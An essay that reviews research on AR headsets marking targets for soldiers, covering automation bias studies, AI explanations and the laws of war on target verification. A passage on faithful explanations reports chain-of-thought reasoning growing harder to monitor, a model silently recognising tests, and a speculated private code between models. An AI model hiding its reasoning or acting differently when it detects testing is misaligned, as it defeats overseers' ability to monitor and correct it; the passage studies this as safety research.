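Students have taken a version of that test in a real headset. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, analysed results from 56 people wearing the HoloLens 2. Microsoft modelled IVAS on the same family of headsets. Each student studied a picture of an object made of toy blocks for five seconds, then looked for it among 48 similar objects around a room. The headset showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with the object highlighted, or a picture of the object, or it gave no help.

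For half of the students, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials, it indicated a lookalike that differed from the target in two features, such as colour and shape, and the real target was not in the room. The researchers had warned these students that the cues might be unreliable and had given them a way to answer "not present".

Students chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was correct, but only 13% of the time when it was wrong. A wrong map misled them about as much. Accuracy fell less with the picture, from 80% when it was correct to 43% when it was wrong. Students took longer when the cue was wrong, so some probably noticed a problem, but most of those with an arrow or map still picked the lookalike.

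The picture probably helped because it stayed in view. Students could compare it directly with the object, whereas students with an arrow had to compare the object with what they remembered, so forgetting accounts for some of the errors. Students without any cue were wrong 35% of the time. But an error rate near 90% is far higher, and Warden and colleagues attribute most of the excess to students following the arrow without checking.

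Whether the students relied on the arrow too much depends on how serious an error is. If the arrow is right in ten trials out of twelve, their accuracy is (10 × 89% + 2 × 13%) / 12, or about 76%, which is better than the 65% they managed alone. A student who only wants to be right as often as possible should use the arrow. But shooting a wrongly marked man is much worse than failing to find a toy, and several correct identifications don't make up for it. The students' mistake was that they stopped looking carefully once the arrow had led them to an object.

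Older military evidence supports this. Warden and colleagues describe an experiment in which soldiers received a cue to possible enemies, either on a handheld display or as an arrow in a headset. The cue was right 85% of the time. The headset arrow helped more than the handheld cue when it was right and did more harm when it marked something that was not a target. It also made soldiers less likely to notice unmarked threats. Marking a location directly in soldiers' view saves them the effort of translating it from a map, but it also seems to remove a chance to doubt the cue.

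Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, had expected the opposite, because they thought people who didn't have to translate a map would have more attention left for judging the AI's advice. Their 32 participants, recruited at a university, wore an Apple Vision Pro in a two-storey building and had 20 seconds to choose which of four imaginary coffee machines would give them coffee soonest, given the walking distance and the queue. An "X-ray" view showed the building's interior, the machines and the queues at life size through the walls. A minimap showed the same information on a flat plan. In half of the trials, an AI recommended a machine. Of every eight recommendations, five were the best choice, two were middling and one was the worst, which the researchers scored as 75% accuracy.

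Participants accepted an average of 1.41 poor recommendations in every eight trials with the X-ray view, against 0.72 with the minimap. Three of the eight recommendations were poor, so X-ray users accepted nearly half of the poor ones and minimap users about a quarter. This alone doesn't prove that the AI influenced them, because they might have picked the same bad machines unaided. But compared with trials the researchers ran without AI, wrong advice made X-ray users less accurate, while it made no significant difference to minimap users.

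With the X-ray view, participants also rejected the AI's suggestion in favor of a worse option more often, in an average of 1.63 trials against 0.84 with the minimap. This suggests they were worse at telling good advice from bad, not just more trusting, probably because the view was hard to read. Figures in a queue hid one another, and a machine just behind a wall looked close even if the route to it was long. Without any AI, participants scored 0.66 out of 1 with the X-ray view and 0.88 with the minimap. In interviews, 22 of the 32 said that with the minimap they made their own choice before consulting the AI. With the X-ray view, participants often started from the AI's choice. They felt equally confident with both views.

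Choosing a coffee machine is very different from choosing whom to shoot, and showing a queue through a wall is different from drawing a box around a visible man. The X-ray view also helped people point more accurately to where their chosen machine was. Still, blue force tracking and drone reports will put symbols on people behind walls, and a soldier who can't see the person has no easy way to check the symbol.

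### Advice about friend and foe

An arrow shows a soldier where to look, but a label such as "hostile" also gives a judgment that the soldier has to make. The best evidence on how military personnel treat that kind of advice comes from studies using computer screens, so it applies more directly to command posts than to headsets.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, surveyed 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail, which were partly or fully obscured. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and the cadets could then keep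 or change their answer.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an earlier run of the same experiment. Horowitz and Kahn ran that earlier version in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published it in 2024. They found that overreliance was highest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The cadets knew considerably more about AI than the comparison group, so there was some reason to expect them to do better.

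The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| AI wrong, person switched to its answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| AI right, person did not switch | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

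The last row comes from a regression, and its figures differ from those in the second row because they use a different denominator. The second row's 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The regression includes only the trials with wrong advice, which were roughly half, so the rates roughly doubled. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI. The last row's 8.3% and 18.2% are better estimates of how often wrong advice changes people's minds. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

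The figures for rejecting correct advice call for more caution. If the AI was right in about half of the trials, then the 44% of all trials counted as rejections of correct advice make up nearly nine in ten of the trials where the advice was correct. Cadets are unlikely to have rejected that much good advice. Most of them had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The finding that cadets reject correct advice as often as civilians is therefore much weaker than the finding that wrong advice misleads them less.

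It is also unclear why the AI misleads the cadets less. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may be responsible, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, which gave the civilians good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for this difference, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and chatbots became commonplace in between. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but people's willingness to trust an AI may still depend on it.

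The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI, so the experiment may have measured ordinary advice-taking more than anything specific to machines. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response was reasonable in principle, but the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right, because the researchers had randomised accuracy separately. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested a headset could mislead its soldiers in the same way.

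The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the AI did not flag it. Cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so these errors could not occur. This is a serious gap for headsets, because a soldier might overlook a gunman the display has not marked.

Australian trainee officers paid even less attention to an AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report simulations from 2024 with 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner controlling a remote weapon 500 metres away, watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds on a screen, and clicked a mouse to shoot. In one set of clips, a stranger with a rifle or a camera approached a friendly soldier. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively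 identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of commercial recognition software, and others had none.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues think people may prefer to trust their own eyes, and note that they had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. A warning can't be the whole explanation, because the students with the toy blocks were also warned and still followed the arrow. The trainees had a better view of what they were judging. They could watch the person for many seconds, and a "rifle" label added little to what they could see in the video.

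However, it isn't clear that trainees were right to ignore the labels. In the clips where a stranger held either a rifle or a camera, trainees made the wrong choice far more often when it was a camera, and correct labels did not measurably improve their choices. The experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### Speed, workload and orders

The cadets and trainees worked alone at screens and risked nothing. There are several reasons to think soldiers in the field would defer to the AI more than these participants did.

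Kahn and colleagues note that pressure to decide faster could lead officers to hand decisions over to systems they know make errors. Comparing a marked object with the evidence takes time, and a soldier in an alley may have two seconds. The cadets also had a time limit and still seldom gave way to wrong advice, but they had committed to an answer before the advice arrived, and the survey reminded them of it. A headset may draw a box around a man before the soldier has formed any view of him. The coffee-machine interviews suggest that this order matters, since the people misled were those who started from the AI's choice. A survey that always asks for a first opinion could therefore understate how much soldiers defer to an overlay, even with a realistic time limit.

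Workload has a similar effect, and the clearest example comes from command posts. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with 20. If 20 people produce as many targets as 2,000 did, each answers for a hundred times as many and can't examine every one as closely. The software may do much of the old work well, but a person's approval is less of a check than it used to be.

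Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that merely placing a person in front of the machine is a false comfort. Requiring a human to control every step can even add to the burden on someone already under stress. Kahn's example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does the job more safely. Deference is sometimes correct, but a catapult launch is a narrow event that the navy has repeated and tested many times, unlike telling a pipe from a rifle at dusk. The example supports deferring to a machine when there is evidence that it does better than a person, but a soldier with a new headset may lack that evidence.

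*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a 2025 study of people looking for undersea threats with automatic cues. When tired, they used the cues about as sensibly as when alert, and their detection rate with the cues held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms. The study did not use headsets, and it does not support the idea that fatigue makes people follow cues blindly. It does suggest that an exhausted soldier could be more confident in a mistake, and would later report that confidence to an investigator.

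Long experience with a system could matter more than any of these, and short experiments can't reproduce it. The students searching for toy blocks did only 12 trials with each kind of cue. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a soldier sees 40 markings a day and one in 400 is wrong, errors will come ten days apart on average, and the soldier will have little reason to expect the next one.

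Experience can also lead soldiers to rely on the AI too little. A detector with a threshold low enough to catch nearly every gunman may mark mostly harmless people. Warden and colleagues observe that people usually notice false alarms more readily than misses and reduce their reliance accordingly. A patrol that has walked past dozens of marked farmers may well ignore the box around a real gunman. A threshold set low to avoid missing gunmen could then lead soldiers to miss them, and the engineers' tests would not show the problem because they measure the detector without the soldier.

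The effects of orders and feelings about blame are harder to study. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which a person defers to a machine partly because sharing the decision softens any guilt if it goes badly. Their own experiment could hardly have detected this, because a mouse click in a simulation causes no guilt worth avoiding. Kahn and colleagues raise the risk that commanders might also instruct soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. A soldier who then fires at a marked figure is obeying an instruction, so tests of how readily individuals take advice would not measure this. Commanders could also order soldiers to look twice.

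These arguments are plausible, and they are good reason not to treat 8.3% as an estimate for combat, but they don't provide a better one. No experiment described here put soldiers under fire or gave them months with a headset, and combat might make people distrust a new device as easily as depend on it. But the students who followed the wrong arrow were rested, unhurried and forewarned, so people can evidently defer strongly to a device without the stress of battle.

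### Why either error weakens a justification

The students with the arrow and the Australian trainees seem to have behaved so differently mainly because checking was hard for the students and easy for the trainees. A soldier facing a man with a rifle at 20 metres in daylight will probably pay little attention to a label, right or wrong. A soldier at dusk, looking at a long object in an upstairs window 150 metres away, is in the students' position, with a poor view, little time, and a box that may appear before the soldier has formed an opinion. If the boxes have also been right all week, the soldier is likely to rely on them too much.

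Unfortunately, these are also the conditions in which a marking is most useful, since soldiers don't need help to see what is plainly visible. An army therefore can't prevent overreliance just by telling soldiers to trust their eyes, because in these conditions they may see very little.

A soldier who fires because of the box can say afterwards only that the headset marked the man. This may be a respectable reason if tests have shown that such boxes are reliable at that distance and in that light. The soldier will probably add that the man seemed to be holding a rifle. But someone who has seen a red box around a dim shape may see a rifle there partly because of the box. The investigator then hears two reasons to shoot, but one may depend on the other, as with the copied drone report that looked like independent confirmation.

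A soldier who rejects a correct marking faces a different difficulty. Suppose that the headset had labelled the man "unarmed" and the soldier fired anyway. A recording would show that the correct label was in view, and hindsight would make it seem more obviously right than it was at the time. Kahn and colleagues cite the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew overrode their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988. The soldier might reply that the labels were usually wrong, which would be a good answer if it were true of labels at that range, but not if the soldier was generalizing from a few annoying mistakes in training.

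To defend their decisions, the soldier who followed the box and the soldier who ignored the label both need to know how often the headset is right in conditions like those at the window. They can't work this out from how sure they felt, since the people choosing coffee machines felt equally sure whether they were choosing well or badly.

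## Do explanations from the AI lead to better decisions?

A soldier who sees only a red box in the headset cannot tell a good marking from a bad one. If the headset also showed why the software drew the box, the soldier might accept the good markings and question the bad ones. But the explanation might just make every box more convincing.

Suppose that a detector marks 100 men as gunmen and is right about 70 of them, and that soldiers accept 80% of both the correct and the incorrect marks. The table compares this with two hypothetical cases, one in which explanations make every mark more persuasive and one in which they help soldiers tell correct marks from incorrect ones.

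| | Correct marks accepted, out of 70 | Wrong marks accepted, out of 30 | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| Useful explanation | 63 | 12 | 75 |

Soldiers accept fewer marks with the useful explanation than with none. The useful explanation would rank last of the three in a study that counted only acceptances, so evidence that an explanation increases trust doesn't show that it improves decisions.

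### What the headset could show

*XAIR* (Xu, Todi and colleagues, 2023), a framework for designing explanations in AR glasses, sorts explanations into seven types by content. A patrol could use only some of them, since a general explanation of how a model works is better suited to a classroom.

A confidence figure takes almost no extra work to produce, because the detector has already computed it. The network gives each possible label a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If "person with rifle" scores 4 and "person with tool" scores 2, the rifle label gets e^4 / (e^4 + e^2), or 88%. If such figures prove too high in tests, engineers can correct them, for example by dividing every raw score by the same constant. Dividing by 2 would turn the 88% into 73%. The leading label would stay the same, but a soldier who would fire at 88%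 might wait at 73%. Neither figure accounts for anything missing from the list of labels. If the engineers had not included a label for tools, softmax would still divide the full 100% among the remaining labels, and the detector could label the man with the pipe a rifleman with high confidence.

Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. One way to make them is to cover the image patch by patch, run the detector again each time, and record how far the score falls. The map can expose a detector that reacts to the window frame instead of the man. But for the man with the pipe, it would probably highlight the pipe, and the soldier might think the software had found a weapon. The colour only shows where the evidence is, and the same patch would be highlighted for a rifle. At 150 metres, the map could hardly separate the object from his arms.

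The software could also display similar past cases. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers, so a program can search for the training images with the most similar lists. A related technique, influence functions, estimates which training images most affected the output. Suppose a soldier is looking at a distant figure at dusk, and the three closest images all show riflemen at 30 metres in bright sun. An attentive soldier could infer that the detector had little training on cases like this one, but a soldier in a hurry might just see three men with rifles and expect the fourth to have one too. The search also always returns a closest image, however poor the match, and that image may resemble the current one more in its brickwork than in the object the man is holding.

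A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the output, such as "without the rifle-shaped object, no alert". The software can find one by erasing the object and running the detector again, as an engineer could do after the event. The statement could be true of the man with the pipe, since the pipe did set off the alert, but the words "rifle-shaped" suggest a rifle. It may be just as true that the software would have drawn no box in better light, or with a slightly higher threshold. A soldier who read "in daylight, no alert" would probably look again. The display's designer decides which of these statements the soldier sees.

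Source data show where a marking came from, such as a drone crew's report from 40 minutes ago. Providing them requires no analysis of the network, but the records of each marking's origin must be preserved until they reach the display. Source data can reveal that a report is old, or that two symbols on the same man come from one camera. They mislead mainly through what the software selects to show. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a hypothetical command-post system that ranks targets and gives each one a confidence level, an estimate of collateral damage and its sources, which include intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts. An analyst who sees three supporting sources can't tell from the list whether the software left out a fourth that contradicted them, or how many targets it never listed.

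Finally, a language model could put any of this into a sentence, such as "man with long weapon, same window as earlier report". Soldiers could ask it how old the report was, as they would ask a scout. But a language model can write a fluent reason even when it has no information about the real one. If it receives only the photograph and the label "person with rifle", it can use the photograph to compose a reason why someone might apply that label. The shoppers in the stocking experiment may have done something similar when they praised the fabric of identical stockings.

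### When people bother to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews early civilian studies in which people accepted an AI's wrong answers at least as often when it gave reasons as when it didn't. In some of them, explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, as in the middle row of the table, even when humans had written the explanations. The mere presence of an explanation may make a system seem trustworthy, or it may fix people's attention on the AI's answer before they have thought of their own.

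Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from it. In a simplified version, let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, L the loss from a wrong answer, and c the effort of checking, measured on the same scale as L. Following the AI blindly loses pL on average, so a check that catches every error is worthwhile if c is less than pL. An explanation reduces overreliance if it brings c below pL. In one of the earlier studies, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its total by listing the ingredients. Checking each ingredient took about as much work as estimating the whole meal, so people had little reason to use the explanation.

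The researchers tested this account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them, correctly 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests had chosen correctly about 83.5% of the time, so neither the people nor the AI was clearly better. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

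In small and medium mazes, drawing the path did not clearly reduce how often people accepted a wrong exit, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid, the 85 people who saw the path as well as the suggestion accepted fewer wrong exits and got more mazes right than the 85 who saw only the suggestion. Following a coloured line to see whether it hits a wall is quicker than solving a maze that size.

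The form of the explanation mattered a great deal. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people did no better than with the bare suggestion, although the words held the same information as the line. In the most obvious version, the line turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. But only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each. Even if all 45 decisions were independent, the true rate of accepting wrong exits could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

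As predicted, participants also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, accepting every suggestion costs an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. Participants didn't know the exact error rate, but they had seen the AI make mistakes in practice rounds. Overreliance was therefore partly a choice about effort, which is more encouraging than an inability to resist a machine's advice.

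On this account, soldiers have a strong reason to check, since a wrong answer may lead them to kill an innocent man. But checking can also be dangerous, because a real gunman may fire during the two seconds it takes. And after hundreds of correct markings, a soldier may stop reading the explanations for the same reason that people stop reading the small print.

The maze explanations also let people verify the AI's suggestion, which battlefield explanations will seldom do. If the path reached the exit without crossing a wall, the exit was right, and the researchers made sure that the path to a wrong exit always crossed one. No explanation a headset could give for "this man is hostile" would settle the question in this way. A confidence of 73% or a highlighted pipe is compatible with either answer. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is an enlarged, sharper image of the man from another camera,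 because the soldier could compare it directly with the label. The students searching for toy blocks benefited from a similar comparison when their cue was a picture of the object.

Designers can also make people think before they rely on the AI, for example by making them wait for its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people accept correct advice less often. The participants did best with the designs they liked least and trusted least. An army that chose between displays by asking soldiers which one they preferred could easily choose one that leads to worse decisions.

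### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military test of explanations studied command-post targeting, not headsets. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and asked participants to decide on strikes. The intelligence behind each strike came from either the AI or human analysts.

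*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study that the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

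The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the added detail as "explainable AI" features and reports that they reduced aversion to the algorithm and led to more thoughtful evaluations. According to a reader's comment below the post that gives details from the paper, each scenario in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data. The comment also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

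These results concern approval, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives a rate of correct decisions or indicates that each scenario had a correct answer. In its project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the team asks whether people defer more to AI or to human analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that source data change people's willingness to approve a strike on an AI's recommendation, but it doesn't show that they approve the right strikes more often. The explanation could have worked like either the useful one or the persuasive one in the table.

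To find out whether the detail in an explanation helps people judge a recommendation, researchers could include scenarios in which the source data contradict it. For example, the system might recommend striking a house because a commander is inside, while one of its three sources is a phone signal from the previous day. If approval fell in such cases and rose when the sources were sound, the detail would be helping people judge. If approval rose in both, the detail would mainly be making the system look careful. Thinking harder about the sources makes the better outcome more likely, but people can still go wrong if the sources were badly chosen.

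The experiments that found aversion to AI compared trust in AI with trust in humans, so people could have trusted the AI less than humans and still trusted both too much. Suppose that half of all recommended strikes were unjustified, and that people approved 80% of the analysts' recommendations and 70% of the AI's. Of every 100 strikes the AI recommended, they would approve at least 20 unjustified ones. The West Point cadets, by contrast, took advice from humans and AI about equally often, perhaps because identifying an aircraft involves no bystanders.

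Another reader on Schneier on Security points out that the result seems to conflict with reports from Gaza, mentioned in the paper, that some operators of the Israeli system Lavender approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The result and the reports could both be true. Participants in an experiment know that researchers are studying them, and they have no backlog of targets or commander asking for more. Checking each recommendation takes much more work when there are thousands to process, and the reluctance people show in a survey may not last. The experiments are stronger evidence of how people regard intelligence from AI when they have time to consider it than of how they handle it in a busy command post.

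### Reading an explanation in a headset

Unlike a desk computer, a headset can place an explanation right beside the thing it explains, but reading it takes visual attention away from, say, a street the wearer is already watching. Xu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta Reality Labs, built XAIR around when, what and how to explain. Although Meta is now involved in EagleEye, XAIR addresses everyday consumer use.

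The researchers surveyed 506 people about five everyday situations, such as getting music suggestions while brushing their teeth, podcast suggestions while driving and recipe suggestions at dinner. About 90% wanted explanations, but only 14% wanted them all the time. Most preferred to see them when they needed them, typically when a suggestion was new or odd. The most popular type, which 42% found useful, gave details of the AI's inputs or outputs, including its data sources. Measures of certainty were useful to 31%. Twelve specialists in AI and design then refined the framework in workshops.

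Xu and colleagues recommend keeping an explanation ready for every output but, by default, showing it only when the user asks, since people wearing AR glasses have little attention to spare. The glasses may offer an explanation unprompted if the user seems surprised, which sensors might detect from facial expression and gaze, or if the type of output is unfamiliar. They also advise against interrupting users during demanding tasks.

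In combat, parts of this advice conflict. An unexpected red box at an upstairs window should be explained immediately because it surprises the soldier, but the soldier's task is so demanding that there is also reason to show nothing. Waiting for the soldier to ask doesn't resolve the conflict, because a soldier holding a rifle may have no free hand and no time. The soldier also has to suspect the box before asking about it, and the students who followed the wrong arrow mostly picked the wrong object anyway.

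Reading speed limits how long an explanation can be. People read roughly four words a second when nothing distracts them, so "reported 40 minutes ago" takes about a second. "Long object near right hand, 73% confidence, matches drone report from 40 minutes ago" takes about three and a half seconds, during which the soldier isn't watching the man's hands. The written directions in the maze experiment failed even for people without that distraction.

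XAIR allows for explanations that are part of the scene, such as a highlighted outline around an object, so users don't have to read text in a separate window. A headset could draw software detections with dashed lines and human reports with solid ones, and fade a symbol as the report ages. A trained soldier could take this in at a glance. But soldiers would have to learn what the markings mean, and a faded symbol might lead someone to discount a gunman who had stayed at the same window. Explanations could also be spoken. In the survey's driving scene, people preferred spoken explanations to visual ones by a margin of 40%, but soldiers may have to listen for gunfire and a squad radio at the same time, which drivers seldom do.

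The survey recorded what people like, which may differ from what helps them. Xu and colleagues later had 10 designers try the framework. Another 12 people used a working system based on the resulting designs and found it easy to use and trustworthy. This is a fair test for a kitchen assistant, because a poor choice of spice harms nobody. XAIR also lists building trust as a possible goal of an explanation. Another goal it lists, helping users understand errors and adjust their expectations of the system, would suit a targeting display much better. Testing for that goal would require showing people errors.

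Soldiers can receive some explanations before a patrol instead of at the moment of decision. They could spend ten minutes in safety looking at examples of the detector's mistakes at dusk. This gives them a reason to doubt boxes on distant figures in poor light, and they can recall it faster than they could read a sentence, though they can't use it to judge whether a particular box is wrong.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

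All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output and not just a plausible story. The time and source of a report are faithful if the records are correct. An explanation written by a language model is much harder to verify. Engineers can test it by changing an input it doesn't mention and checking whether the output changes. Suppose the headset gives "long weapon" as the reason for an alert, but the alert disappears when engineers delete an old drone report from the input and leave the picture unchanged. The explanation omitted a cause, and a soldier who read it would have thought the alert was based on fresh evidence.

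Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is becoming a less complete explanation of the answer. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, they can do more of the work internally, so the written steps may leave out more of what produced the answer. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), many monitoring techniques are new, nobody understands their limits well, and some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

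Researchers can instead examine the numbers inside the model, called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to translate activations into ordinary language. One copy receives a set of activations and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

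Researchers have used the method to find things that the model's own text omitted. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they found internal signs that the model had recognised some situations as tests but had not said so. They confirmed such findings with independent methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

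But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even for making sense to a person. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code that used a remark about the weather to mean a rifle, and the reconstruction would still be excellent. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative with training, which is some evidence against this, but a soldier or an investigator would need to know that a particular description was true. According to Lindsey, such tools already feed into Anthropic's monitoring of its models, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

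A complete account of how a large model works is further off. Lindsey's team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams are still trying to understand models. Lindsey reports growing demand for investigations into why a model misbehaved, which often depend on what it was "thinking" when it acted. An officer investigating a shooting might have a similar question about a headset's language model, but would need access to the model's internals and a record of its exact input.

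Other researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In an early image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with no increase in network size or change in training data, 99 to 100% of them were. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models also behave in ways that people can describe briefly and predict. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and describing each neuron still falls far short of explaining how thousands of them combine to produce one output.

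The results on image networks matter most for target marking, because a detector that draws boxes is more like these networks than like a chatbot. Suppose Cammarata is right and engineers could describe every neuron in the headset's detector. They might find that one neuron responds to long, thin objects held across the body, and that it responded strongly to the man at the window. This would faithfully explain the red box. But they could have given the same explanation if he had been holding a rifle, because the camera recorded the object as a smudge less than a pixel wide.

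## What do the rules on lethal force require people to explain?

Engineers might be able to explain why the headset drew a box around the man with the pipe, but no treaty on the conduct of war mentions explaining software. The rules that apply to the shot mostly predate the detector by decades, and they place duties on people. Soldiers and commanders need good grounds for an attack, and states must investigate suspected war crimes. More recent texts from governments and international bodies do mention explainable or understandable AI, but most are not legally binding, and several concern autonomous weapons rather than headsets.

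### What attackers must establish

The most basic duty in IHL is distinction. Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and combatants gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. A camera can't capture some of the facts that determine whether someone may be attacked. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who wants the weapons for personal gain isn't, even though a detector would register the same person and rifle in both cases.

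Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the civilian harm that attackers should expect from it is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. There is no formula for this comparison. It hardly arises when a soldier fires one bullet at a gunman alone at a window, but a soldier who sends a loitering munition through the window has to consider who else is in the flat, which a headset that marks only the gunman does not show.

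Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a weapon or a moment that puts fewer civilians at risk, and calling off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is a civilian. The precaution that matters most for a marking is target verification. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Customary law includes the same rule, so it also applies to countries that have not ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

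The legal scholar Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces how states arrived at the word "feasible". One draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective. Britain objected that this absolute duty was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on a duty of effort instead. Precautions are feasible if they are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including the danger to the attacker's own side. The patrol therefore need not cross an open street under fire to get a better look at the window. The soldier who shot the man with the pipe did not break this rule merely by being wrong.

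During the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Most states now reject that limit. Britain's military manual extends the responsibility to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", provided they have some discretion over the attack. On this view, a rifleman who decides to shoot at a marked figure has a duty to verify the target, as a general does when approving an air strike, although much less verification is feasible for a rifleman with two seconds to decide.

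### What the soldier could have known

Investigators judge these decisions on the information reasonably available at the time. That wording comes from a declaration Britain made when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, not from Article 57. In it, Britain stated its understanding that people responsible for attacks have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them from all sources.

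The idea is older than the Protocol. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had devastated Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have concluded, given how the situation looked to him, that the destruction was necessary. Later courts have put more weight on whether the belief was reasonable. According to Sari, the appeal judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić asked in 2019 whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the available information, that an object was contributing to military action.

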